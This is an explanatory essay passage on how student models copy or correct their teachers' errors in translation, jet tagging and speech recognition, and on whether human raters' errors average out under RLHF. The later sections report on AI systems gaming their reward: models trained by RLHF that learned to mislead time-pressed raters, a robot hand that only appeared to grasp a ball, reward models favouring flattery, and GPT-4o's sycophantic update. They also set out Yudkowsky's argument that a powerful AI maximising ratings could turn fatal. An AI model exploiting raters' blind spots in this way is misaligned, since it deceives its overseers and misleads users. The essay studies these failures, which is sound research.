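Training on unrelated facts can also erase what a model already knows. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that when a model trained on facts about new people, its accuracy on people it already knew fell faster than it learned the new facts. Mixing old facts into the new training data only partly prevented this. A student that starts with the poet's correct birthday can therefore lose it while learning other labels from the teacher, even if the teacher never mentions the poet.

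## Correction and copying in the same student: translation, speech and particle physics

A teacher used in practice makes several kinds of error at once, so its student can correct some and copy others. Machine translation is a well-documented case, because companies often train a small, fast model on a large model's translations. *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (Dankers and Raunak, 2025) compares such students with models of the same size trained without a teacher.

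### What translation students memorise

The experiments covered five translation directions: German to English, English to German, Polish to English, English to Polish, and French to German. Each had 12 to 48 million training pairs, some of which matched unrelated sentences. For each direction, Dankers and Raunak trained a large teacher on the original pairs, a smaller student on the same source sentences with the teacher's translations, and a baseline of the student's size on the original pairs. The student and the baseline differ only in the translations they learned from.

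Distillation worked by the usual metrics. The English-to-German teacher scored 33.1 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, while the student scored 32.5 and the baseline 30.2.

All three models then translated their training sentences again. The students reproduced the original corpus's translation word for word 3.4% more often than the baselines did. This is weak evidence of memorisation, since a good translation of an easy sentence often matches the original anyway.

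*Extractive memorisation* is stronger evidence. It means a model produces the full training translation after seeing at most three quarters of the source sentence. For example, the corpus pairs a Polish title with "Trinidad and Tobago national football team". When the researchers cut off the Polish words for football, the teacher and the student still wrote "national football team". The shortened title doesn't mention football, so the models must have memorised the translation.

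Among word-for-word matches, extractive memorisation was 57% more common in students than in baselines. From English to German, it occurred in about 22,000 sentences for students and 12,000 for baselines. This happened even though the students' training data included only 18.4% of the original translations, those the teacher had reproduced, while the baselines' training data included all of them.

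Students also memorised the teacher's own translations, which accounted for 59% of their extractive memorisation. One student, given only "Electrical industry in Dominican", translated the phrase and added "AmarillasLatinas.net", a web address from the missing end of the sentence. The teacher didn't add the address when given the same input.

### Repetition that the teacher seldom shows

Translation models sometimes get stuck and write the same words over and over. Dankers and Raunak counted a translation as a repetitive hallucination if it contained the same two-word sequence at least ten times and the source sentence had no such repetition. These are the numbers per 100,000 translations:

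| Direction | Teacher | Student | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 12 | 21 | 14 |
| German to English | 20 | 32 | 23 |
| Polish to English | 21 | 44 | 48 |
| English to Polish | 16 | 37 | 33 |
| French to German | 18 | 73 | 45 |

On average, students produced 31% more of these than baselines, although the difference varied a lot and the Polish-to-English student produced slightly fewer. Simple copying can't explain the increase, because the teachers produced the fewest.

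Part of the cause seems to be that the teacher chose the most probable word at each step, which doesn't always produce the most probable sentence. When the researchers had it compare several candidate translations as it went, the students' repetition rate fell below the baseline's. Small models trained by larger ones don't always hallucinate more. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023), one such model, SMaLL-100, hallucinated significantly less than larger models on languages with little training data, though its translations weren't necessarily better.

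### Where the students corrected their teachers

Dankers and Raunak also scored the original training pairs with a model that estimates translation quality from 0 to 1. For pairs that scored below 0.6, the same students' translations scored higher than both the teachers' and the baselines'. In one case, the corpus had matched a French line about a cheese called Pikauba with a German sentence about a different cheese, made from donkey's milk. The teacher's and the baseline's translations both scored 0.47. The student's scored 0.62, though it still wasn't quite right.

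The students improve on their teachers in two steps. Nothing in the French line predicts donkey's milk, so the teachers mostly ignore such mismatches and write something closer to the source. The students then train on these better translations and reproduce relatively few of the remaining mistakes. Some of the improvement comes from the students' small size, since the baselines also beat the teachers on these pairs, probably because they had less capacity to memorise mismatched translations. The students' lead over the baselines comes from distillation.

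The researchers also looked at up to 10,000 translations per direction in which the teacher was least confident. The students reproduced very few of them, and their own versions scored much higher. For a sentence about a Canadian horse race, the teacher and the baseline both wrote "Stakes" over and over, while the student produced a partly garbled translation. The student can't have learned this from the teacher's output for that sentence, so it must have learned it from its outputs for other sentences.

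Dankers and Raunak then tried to improve the teacher before it generated any training data. They selected 500,000 original pairs for which the teacher was confident and nearly reproduced the given translation, and fine-tuned it on them for just 200 steps. Repetitive hallucinations fell by 55% in the teachers and 59% in their students, with almost no change in BLEU. Fine-tuning on randomly chosen pairs increased these hallucinations by 8% in the teachers and 10% in the students. Extractive memorisation in the students fell by 24% on average, but this result varied too much between translation directions to be reliable. Like any method that selects by confidence, this one would be less effective against errors the teacher makes confidently.

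### Jets at the Large Hadron Collider

In particle physics, a student can often learn from correct labels and a teacher together. Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026), in *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, trained small networks to recognise top quarks. A quark or gluon produced in a collision turns into a narrow spray of particles called a jet. The networks use the particles' energies and directions to distinguish top-quark jets from *background* jets, which come from lighter quarks and gluons.

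Six teachers each taught five students, most of them about a tenth of the teacher's size. The training loss weighted the teacher's soft labels at 0.7 and the true labels at 0.3. All 30 students separated the two kinds of jet better than the same networks trained on true labels alone.

To compare mistakes, the researchers set every network's threshold so that it accepted half of the top jets, then counted the background jets that it also accepted. The test set has about 200,000 background jets. These are the results for one student, a Transformer with 188,000 parameters. The arrows show the change from training alone to training with the teacher, and the teachers' own totals follow from their published error rates:

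| Teacher | Teacher's mistakes | Student's mistakes where the teacher is right | Student's mistakes where the teacher is wrong | Student's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParT | about 510 | 185 → 87 | 329 → 372 | 514 → 459 |
| L-GATr-slim | about 370 | 253 → 88 | 261 → 283 | 514 → 371 |
| ParT, pretrained on other jets | about 310 | 303 → 100 | 211 → 235 | 514 → 335 |

With the strongest teacher, in the last row, distillation removed 203 mistakes and added 24. The student improved only on jets that the teacher classified correctly, and on the jets that the teacher got wrong it did worse than it would have alone. Distillation therefore removed the student's own mistakes and made the student less likely to correct the teacher's.

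Agarwal and colleagues found that all 30 students repeated more of their teacher's mistakes than the same networks trained alone. Much of the overlap came from jets that are hard to classify, since a student without a teacher made 211 of the strongest teacher's roughly 310 mistakes. But the additional shared mistakes came from the particular teacher. When two teachers disagreed about a background jet, a student was more likely to accept it if its own teacher had.

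The first row shows that a student can outperform its teacher without copying fewer of its errors. ParT's student made about 50 fewer mistakes than ParT, even though distillation raised the number they shared from 329 to 372. The true labels in the training loss probably helped the student outperform ParT.

Agarwal and colleagues also divided the jets into ten equal groups by the probability that the teacher gave to the true class. When this probability was high, the student agreed with the teacher even without distillation. In nearly all the other groups, distillation moved the student towards the teacher and closer to the truth. The exception was the lowest tenth of top jets, about half of which the teacher mistook for background. In that group, the student did better than the teacher when trained alone, and distillation made the student worse.

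This is compatible with the translation result, where students ignored what the teacher was unsure about, because the two studies measure confidence differently. Dankers and Raunak measured the teacher's confidence in its own output. By Agarwal and colleagues' definition, a teacher that gives a top jet a 5% probability of being a top jet has low confidence, even though it gives the wrong answer a 95% probability. Both results are consistent with students copying the teacher's mistakes more readily when the teacher gives them a high probability.

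### Removing the teacher's errors before training

Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, sometimes outputs sentences that nobody said, especially during long silences. In *Distil-Whisper*, Gandhi, von Platen and Rush (2023) tried to keep such errors out of the student's training data. Their student kept the part of Whisper that processes audio but only 2 of the 32 layers that generate the text, which made it 5.8 times faster.

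Whisper transcribed about 21,000 hours of speech that already had transcripts. The researchers compared its transcripts with the existing ones by *word error rate*, the number of substituted, missing and inserted words divided by the number of words in the existing transcript. They discarded every clip with a rate above 10%.

In shorter test runs, this filter removed 45.4% of the data and lowered the student's own average word error rate from 13.4% to 11.4%. Removing only the 6.2% of clips with word error rates above 80% lowered the student's rate to 12.1%, so most of the improvement came from removing a small number of very bad transcripts.

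The finished student made different errors from its teacher on long recordings:

| | Whisper | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated five-word sequences | 23,792 | 18,503 |
| Inserted words | 3.3% | 2.1% |
| Substituted words | 3.9% | 5.3% |
| Missing words | 4.5% | 4.2% |
| Word error rate | 11.7% | 11.6% |

The student invented less text but got more of the spoken words wrong, and the two changes nearly cancelled out. The comparison doesn't show how much the filter reduced invented text, because the student also had far fewer layers for generating text.

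The improvement also depends on the kind of audio. Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, had a language model check transcripts for hallucinations:

| Audio | Whisper | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 15.8% | 11.2% |
| Conversational speech | 11.2% | 7.2% |
| Air traffic control | 19.6% | 29.6% |
| Audio altered to mislead models | 57.6% | 64.3% |

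The student had trained on recordings from the same collection of meetings, but not on air traffic control recordings. On air traffic control, its hallucination rate rose by half, while its word error rate rose only from 67.1% to 69.5%. The checking model agreed with a human annotator 60% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 71% of the time, so small differences in hallucination rate mean little.

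Zolkepli argues in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) that filtering hides the problem without correcting it. If Whisper outputs a sentence for a silent clip, the filter deletes the clip, so the student never learns that the correct transcript is empty. Zolkepli didn't test this on Distil-Whisper, but did show that the hallucinations are systematic. On real recordings without speech, 54% of a later Whisper model's outputs exactly matched phrases from a list of known hallucinations, such as "thank you for watching".

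Zolkepli corrects the teacher by training it on silent clips with empty transcripts and clips in which a synthetic voice speaks the listed phrases. The best model wrote words for 2.4% of artificial silent clips, down from 61.9%, and recognised 82.7% of the phrases when they were spoken, up from 69.8%. It still wrote words for 48% of the real recordings without speech. Adding the spoken phrases improved recognition in 32 of 33 comparisons, because a model trained mainly on silence tends to leave out real speech too.

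### Which errors reach the student

Students tend to drop an error that belongs to a single example, like the donkey's milk, and to copy one that recurs on similar inputs. This could also explain extractive memorisation, because the football title is probably one of many that follow the same pattern, and a student could learn it from the titles of other national teams. The students were less likely to reproduce an unusual translation when the teacher had learned it only by training on that exact pair.

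The training objective matters as well. In *ErrOPD* (2026), researchers taught a language model to cut lists off after the seventh item in 2.25% of its answers. They then trained some students with the usual Kullback–Leibler divergence, called the forward version, and others with the reverse version, which swaps the two models' probabilities:

Σₖ *p*ₛ(*k*) log [*p*ₛ(*k*) / *p*ₜ(*k*)]

Students trained with the forward version cut off about 1.5% of their lists, two thirds of the teacher's rate. Students trained with the reverse version cut off none in 6,400 answers. The difference may come from how each version penalizes a student for giving zero probability to something the teacher sometimes does. The forward penalty is infinite, but the reverse penalty here is only −ln(0.9775), or about 0.023. A student that always gave its most probable answer would probably avoid such a rare error under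 either objective.

Unlike the translation students, language models can memorise less when trained by distillation. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher with 12 billion parameters and a student with 1.4 billion on a million web texts. They gave each model 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from a text and checked whether it continued with exactly the next 50. The student did so for 0.07% of the texts, compared with 0.17% for a baseline model of the same size trained without a teacher. The student memorised only 18 of the 1,955 texts that the teacher had memorised and the baseline had not.

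That student learned from soft labels. A student trained on text the teacher wrote picked up 50 of the teacher's memorised texts, 2.7 times as many as the soft-label student, but its overall memorisation rate was also 0.07%. The choice between soft labels and written text therefore can't fully explain why translation students memorise more than their baselines, and nobody has established what does.

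### Why average accuracy hides the copied errors

An average score shows only the balance between errors removed and errors added. The jet student with the strongest teacher made 179 fewer mistakes overall, even though it had taken over 24 from its teacher. Rare failures are even harder to see in an average. The French-to-German student had 28 more repetitive hallucinations per 100,000 translations than its baseline, which would change the percentage of correct translations by less than 0.03 percentage points.

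The student can also do worse on particular kinds of input. *Teacher's pet* (2021) reports that self-distillation raised an image classifier's average accuracy by 0.4 percentage points but lowered accuracy on its ten worst classes by 2.6 points. In *What is Left After Distillation?* (2024), distillation raised a small network's accuracy on ImageNet from 68.6% to 69.7% and significantly changed its accuracy on 212 of the 1,000 classes.

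A more informative test is to score the student separately on inputs the teacher gets right and inputs it gets wrong, and to compare both scores with those of the same network trained without the teacher. This requires enough clean labels to include a fair number of the teacher's mistakes. A teacher that is 99% accurate makes only about ten mistakes in a random sample of 1,000, too few to show whether its student usually copies them.

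## Whether human labellers' errors average out

Developers need better labels than the teacher's to find out which mistakes a student has copied. Such labels are hard to get when the teachers are people, because human judgment is often the best standard available. People also provide much of the training signal for chatbots. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a *reward model* learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the chatbot is trained to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

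### Yudkowsky's argument

MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. The twentieth is about human feedback, and it has four steps:

1. People who rate AI outputs make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors".
2. The best explanation of their ratings includes these errors, so a system that learns to predict the ratings well learns the errors too.
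3. The system has then learned what people will rate highly, which is not quite what they want.
4. An AI that maximises ratings will seek out the cases where the two differ, and if the AI is powerful enough, this is fatal.

The second step is to reject the averaging argument's premise that the student can't predict which labels are wrong. If most raters make the same mistake about some kind of output, the correct label also isn't the most common one for that kind of output.

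The fourth step explains why Yudkowsky expects even a small error rate to do a lot of damage. Suppose 2% of a model's responses have a flaw that raters mistake for a strength, and raters give these responses the highest scores. If the model submits a random response, it submits a flawed one 2% of the time. If it writes 100 responses and submits the one that raters would score highest, the probability that it submits a flawed one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The argument that flawed responses lead to human extinction also depends on claims about what a powerful AI could do, such as deceive or replace the raters. Experiments on classifiers can't test those claims, but they are relevant to the first two steps.

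### Is the MNIST result a counterexample?

In Zack M. Davis's fictional dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), Simplicia, the optimist, finds the argument plausible as philosophy but objects that networks can learn to read the MNIST digits from 20 noisy labels for every correct one. She asks why biased human ratings should then cause more than a small loss of performance. The dialogue breaks off before Doomimir, the pessimist, answers.

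Davis originally wrote "twenty wrong labels", which can't be right. There are only nine wrong digits, so if wrong labels outnumber correct ones by more than nine to one, some wrong digit must be more common than the correct one. The corrected version has "twenty noisy labels", some of which are right by chance.

In the comments, the alignment researcher John Wentworth answered for Doomimir by quoting Yudkowsky's argument. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thought the evidence went against it. Accuracy on MNIST had hardly fallen as wrong labels became more common, even when they favoured digits that networks tend to confuse. Labelling a fixed share of ones as sevens is also a regular error that takes one sentence to describe, so if networks learned such errors, accuracy should have fallen noticeably. Turner also cited OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments, where larger students did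 better with the same weak teacher. He agreed that labelling mistakes would make some things go wrong, but not that they were an obvious route to catastrophe.

Wentworth replied that the correct digit had always been at least as common a label as any wrong one. When the correct digit and a wrong one were equally common, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50%. A network that learns how common each label is and outputs the most common one should stay accurate until a wrong label becomes as common as the correct one, and fail once the wrong label is more common. Yudkowsky's argument concerns cases where people mostly choose the wrong label, which the network would then learn.

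Turner objected that accuracy should then stay flat up to the tie, but one of the paper's graphs showed a steady decline. A commenter suggested that the networks had too little data. This fits the theory of random label noise, in which networks need more data when the correct label has a smaller lead.

Wentworth seems to be right about what the experiment measured. Turner's mislabelled images followed a rule for the class as a whole, but the network couldn't predict which images would be mislabelled, so the result doesn't show what happens when a network can predict the errors. Wentworth thought the experiment had little relevance either way.

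### How many errors did the student copy?

The second dispute was about the weak-to-strong experiments. Wentworth estimated from the published graphs how a typical strong student had gone wrong on a language task. Out of 100 questions:

- The teacher was right on about 60. The student disagreed with it on a tenth of these, which makes 6 errors.
- The teacher was wrong on about 40. The student gave the teacher's answer on 70% of these, which makes 28 errors.

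Wentworth attributed 28 of the student's 34 errors to copying the teacher's mistakes, which would make copying the main cause of its errors.

Another commenter pointed out that this assumes a student trained on clean labels would get all 40 of those questions right. Some questions are hard, and two language models are similar enough to fail on many of the same ones. When teacher and student are about the same size, they give nearly the same answers, and copying may account for almost none of their shared errors. Wentworth took the 70% from graphs of agreement between student and teacher. Those graphs didn't include a student trained on clean labels, so they couldn't show how many of the 28 errors came from copying.

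The performance gap recovered (PGR) gives a rough answer. The student in this estimate is 66% accurate, 6 points better than its teacher, so a student trained on clean labels would have an accuracy of 60 + 6/PGR. On the language tasks, PGR ranged from about 0.2 to more than 0.5:

| PGR | Errors with clean labels | Errors with the teacher's labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 34 | 24 |
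| 0.3 | 20 | 34 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 28 | 34 | 6 |

The weak labels could account for most of the student's errors or for fewer than a fifth of them, depending on the PGR. These are net figures, since a teacher's labels can also prevent some errors.

Goel and colleagues' 180 training runs, published a year later, include the missing comparison. On about 10% of questions, the teacher was wrong and the student trained on clean labels was right. The student trained on the teacher's labels got 28.1% of these wrong, which accounts for roughly 3 of its 17.5 errors per 100 questions. That is a much smaller share than Wentworth's 28 out of 34. But the students in Goel's runs trained with the confidence loss, which is meant to reduce copying, and their teachers were 79% accurate.

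The commenter who criticised the estimate saw a better reason to worry in OpenAI's finding that students copied many of the teacher's errors when those errors were made easy to predict. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) likewise reports that strong students overfit to their teachers' wrong labels. It adds that filtering out those labels can lower the quality of the remaining questions, so the student does poorly on hard ones.

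Another commenter argued that early stopping might keep larger students from getting worse, but their performance would probably level off because training would have to stop so soon. How well early stopping works depends on whether a model learns the task faster than it learns the errors, and on how both speeds change as models grow.

### Predicting the rater or doing the task

Davis's reply to Wentworth drew on a distinction that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano made in 2015. One system might label videos by predicting what a person would say about them, and another by recognising what they show, roughly as a person does. The two agree on ordinary videos, but if a video shows only the text "I'll give you $100 if you classify this as an apple", the first may answer "apple".

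Davis accepted that unknowingly building the first kind of system would be dangerous, but thought only experiments could show which kind training produces. Language models get most of their abilities from pretraining, and RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving far from the pretrained model. That might keep a model closer to the second kind.

Wentworth answered that it isn't hard to work out that a bribe might succeed, and that pretraining on the internet makes this easier because the model learns a lot about how people think. He also cited a robot hand, trained on human ratings, that learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it appeared to grasp the ball. Davis replied that the robot had learned from ratings alone, without pretraining.

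They also disagreed about what would count as evidence. Davis cited a 2020 experiment on summarising text. As the researchers loosened the penalty, human raters liked the summaries more at first and then less, so the raters could see when training had gone too far. Wentworth objected that an experiment judged by human raters can't detect errors that the raters share. If raters believe a common falsehood, or never check citations, a model that learns to exploit this will appear to improve. Another commenter gave the example of a model that writes code with security holes too subtle for its reviewers to notice. The reviewers reward code that looks secure to them, so the model learns to write code that looks secure to them.

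This is the same problem as testing a student against its teacher's labels. Wentworth's solution was to use judges who know more than the raters, and *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes such an experiment. People had only a few minutes per item to judge answers to questions about long texts and solutions to programming problems. The researchers knew which were correct. After RLHF, the models convinced people more often but were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. This supports the first three steps of Yudkowsky's argument, at least for raters with little time. It also shows a mild form of the fourth, since training made the raters' mistakes more common.

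### What people's errors are like

Errors in labelling photographs are much closer to random. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* introduced CIFAR-10N, which has labels from three crowd workers for each of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10. The right-hand column shows what would happen if the workers erred independently and spread their wrong answers evenly over the other nine classes:

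| | Measured | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| A single worker's label is wrong | about 18% | 18% |
| At least one of three labels is wrong | 40% | 44% |
| The majority label is wrong, with ties broken at random | 9% | 6% |

If the workers had all made the same mistakes, all three measured figures would be 18%. Most errors were therefore individual slips, and the correct label was usually the most common one, as the averaging argument requires. But a vote removed only about half the errors instead of two thirds, so the workers shared some mistakes.

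The evidence on predictability is less reassuring, because a network can partly predict which cats people will call dogs. The workers' mistakes depended on the particular image and not only on its class, which made them harder for existing training methods to handle than artificial noise with the same rates of confusion between classes.

Natural errors, such as those in labels from the web, can also do less damage than artificial ones. In *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (2020), Jiang, Huang and colleagues replaced up to 80% of the training images in each class with wrong images that a web search had returned for that class. For comparison, they gave images random labels at the same rates. Networks trained with the web errors were more accurate, probably because a wrong search result often resembles the right kind of image. However, the networks didn't always learn the correct pattern before they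 learned the web errors, so early stopping may be less useful here than against random noise. Search engines and people describing images online made these errors, so they are only indirect evidence about paid raters.

Preferences between chatbot responses are closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind, and people do share biases in these preferences. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) found that when raters had judged responses equally correct, they tended to prefer the more typical wording, meaning text to which a pretrained model assigned a higher probability. Adding raters wouldn't remove this bias, because most of them share it.

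A reward model can also exaggerate a bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models on pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature: length, formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. The models chose the response with more of it in over 60% of pairs, and their choices conflicted with people's in about 40%. The paper traces this partly to patterns in the human preference data used for training. The models learned a rule that predicts many human choices, but applied it where people would not. This supports the second step of the argument, although part of the error is the models' own and not copied from their raters.

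In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Users' taste for agreement hadn't averaged out, even across a very large number of them. But many users also noticed the flattery and complained, so OpenAI could correct it. Wentworth is concerned with errors that neither raters nor developers notice, which would draw no complaints.
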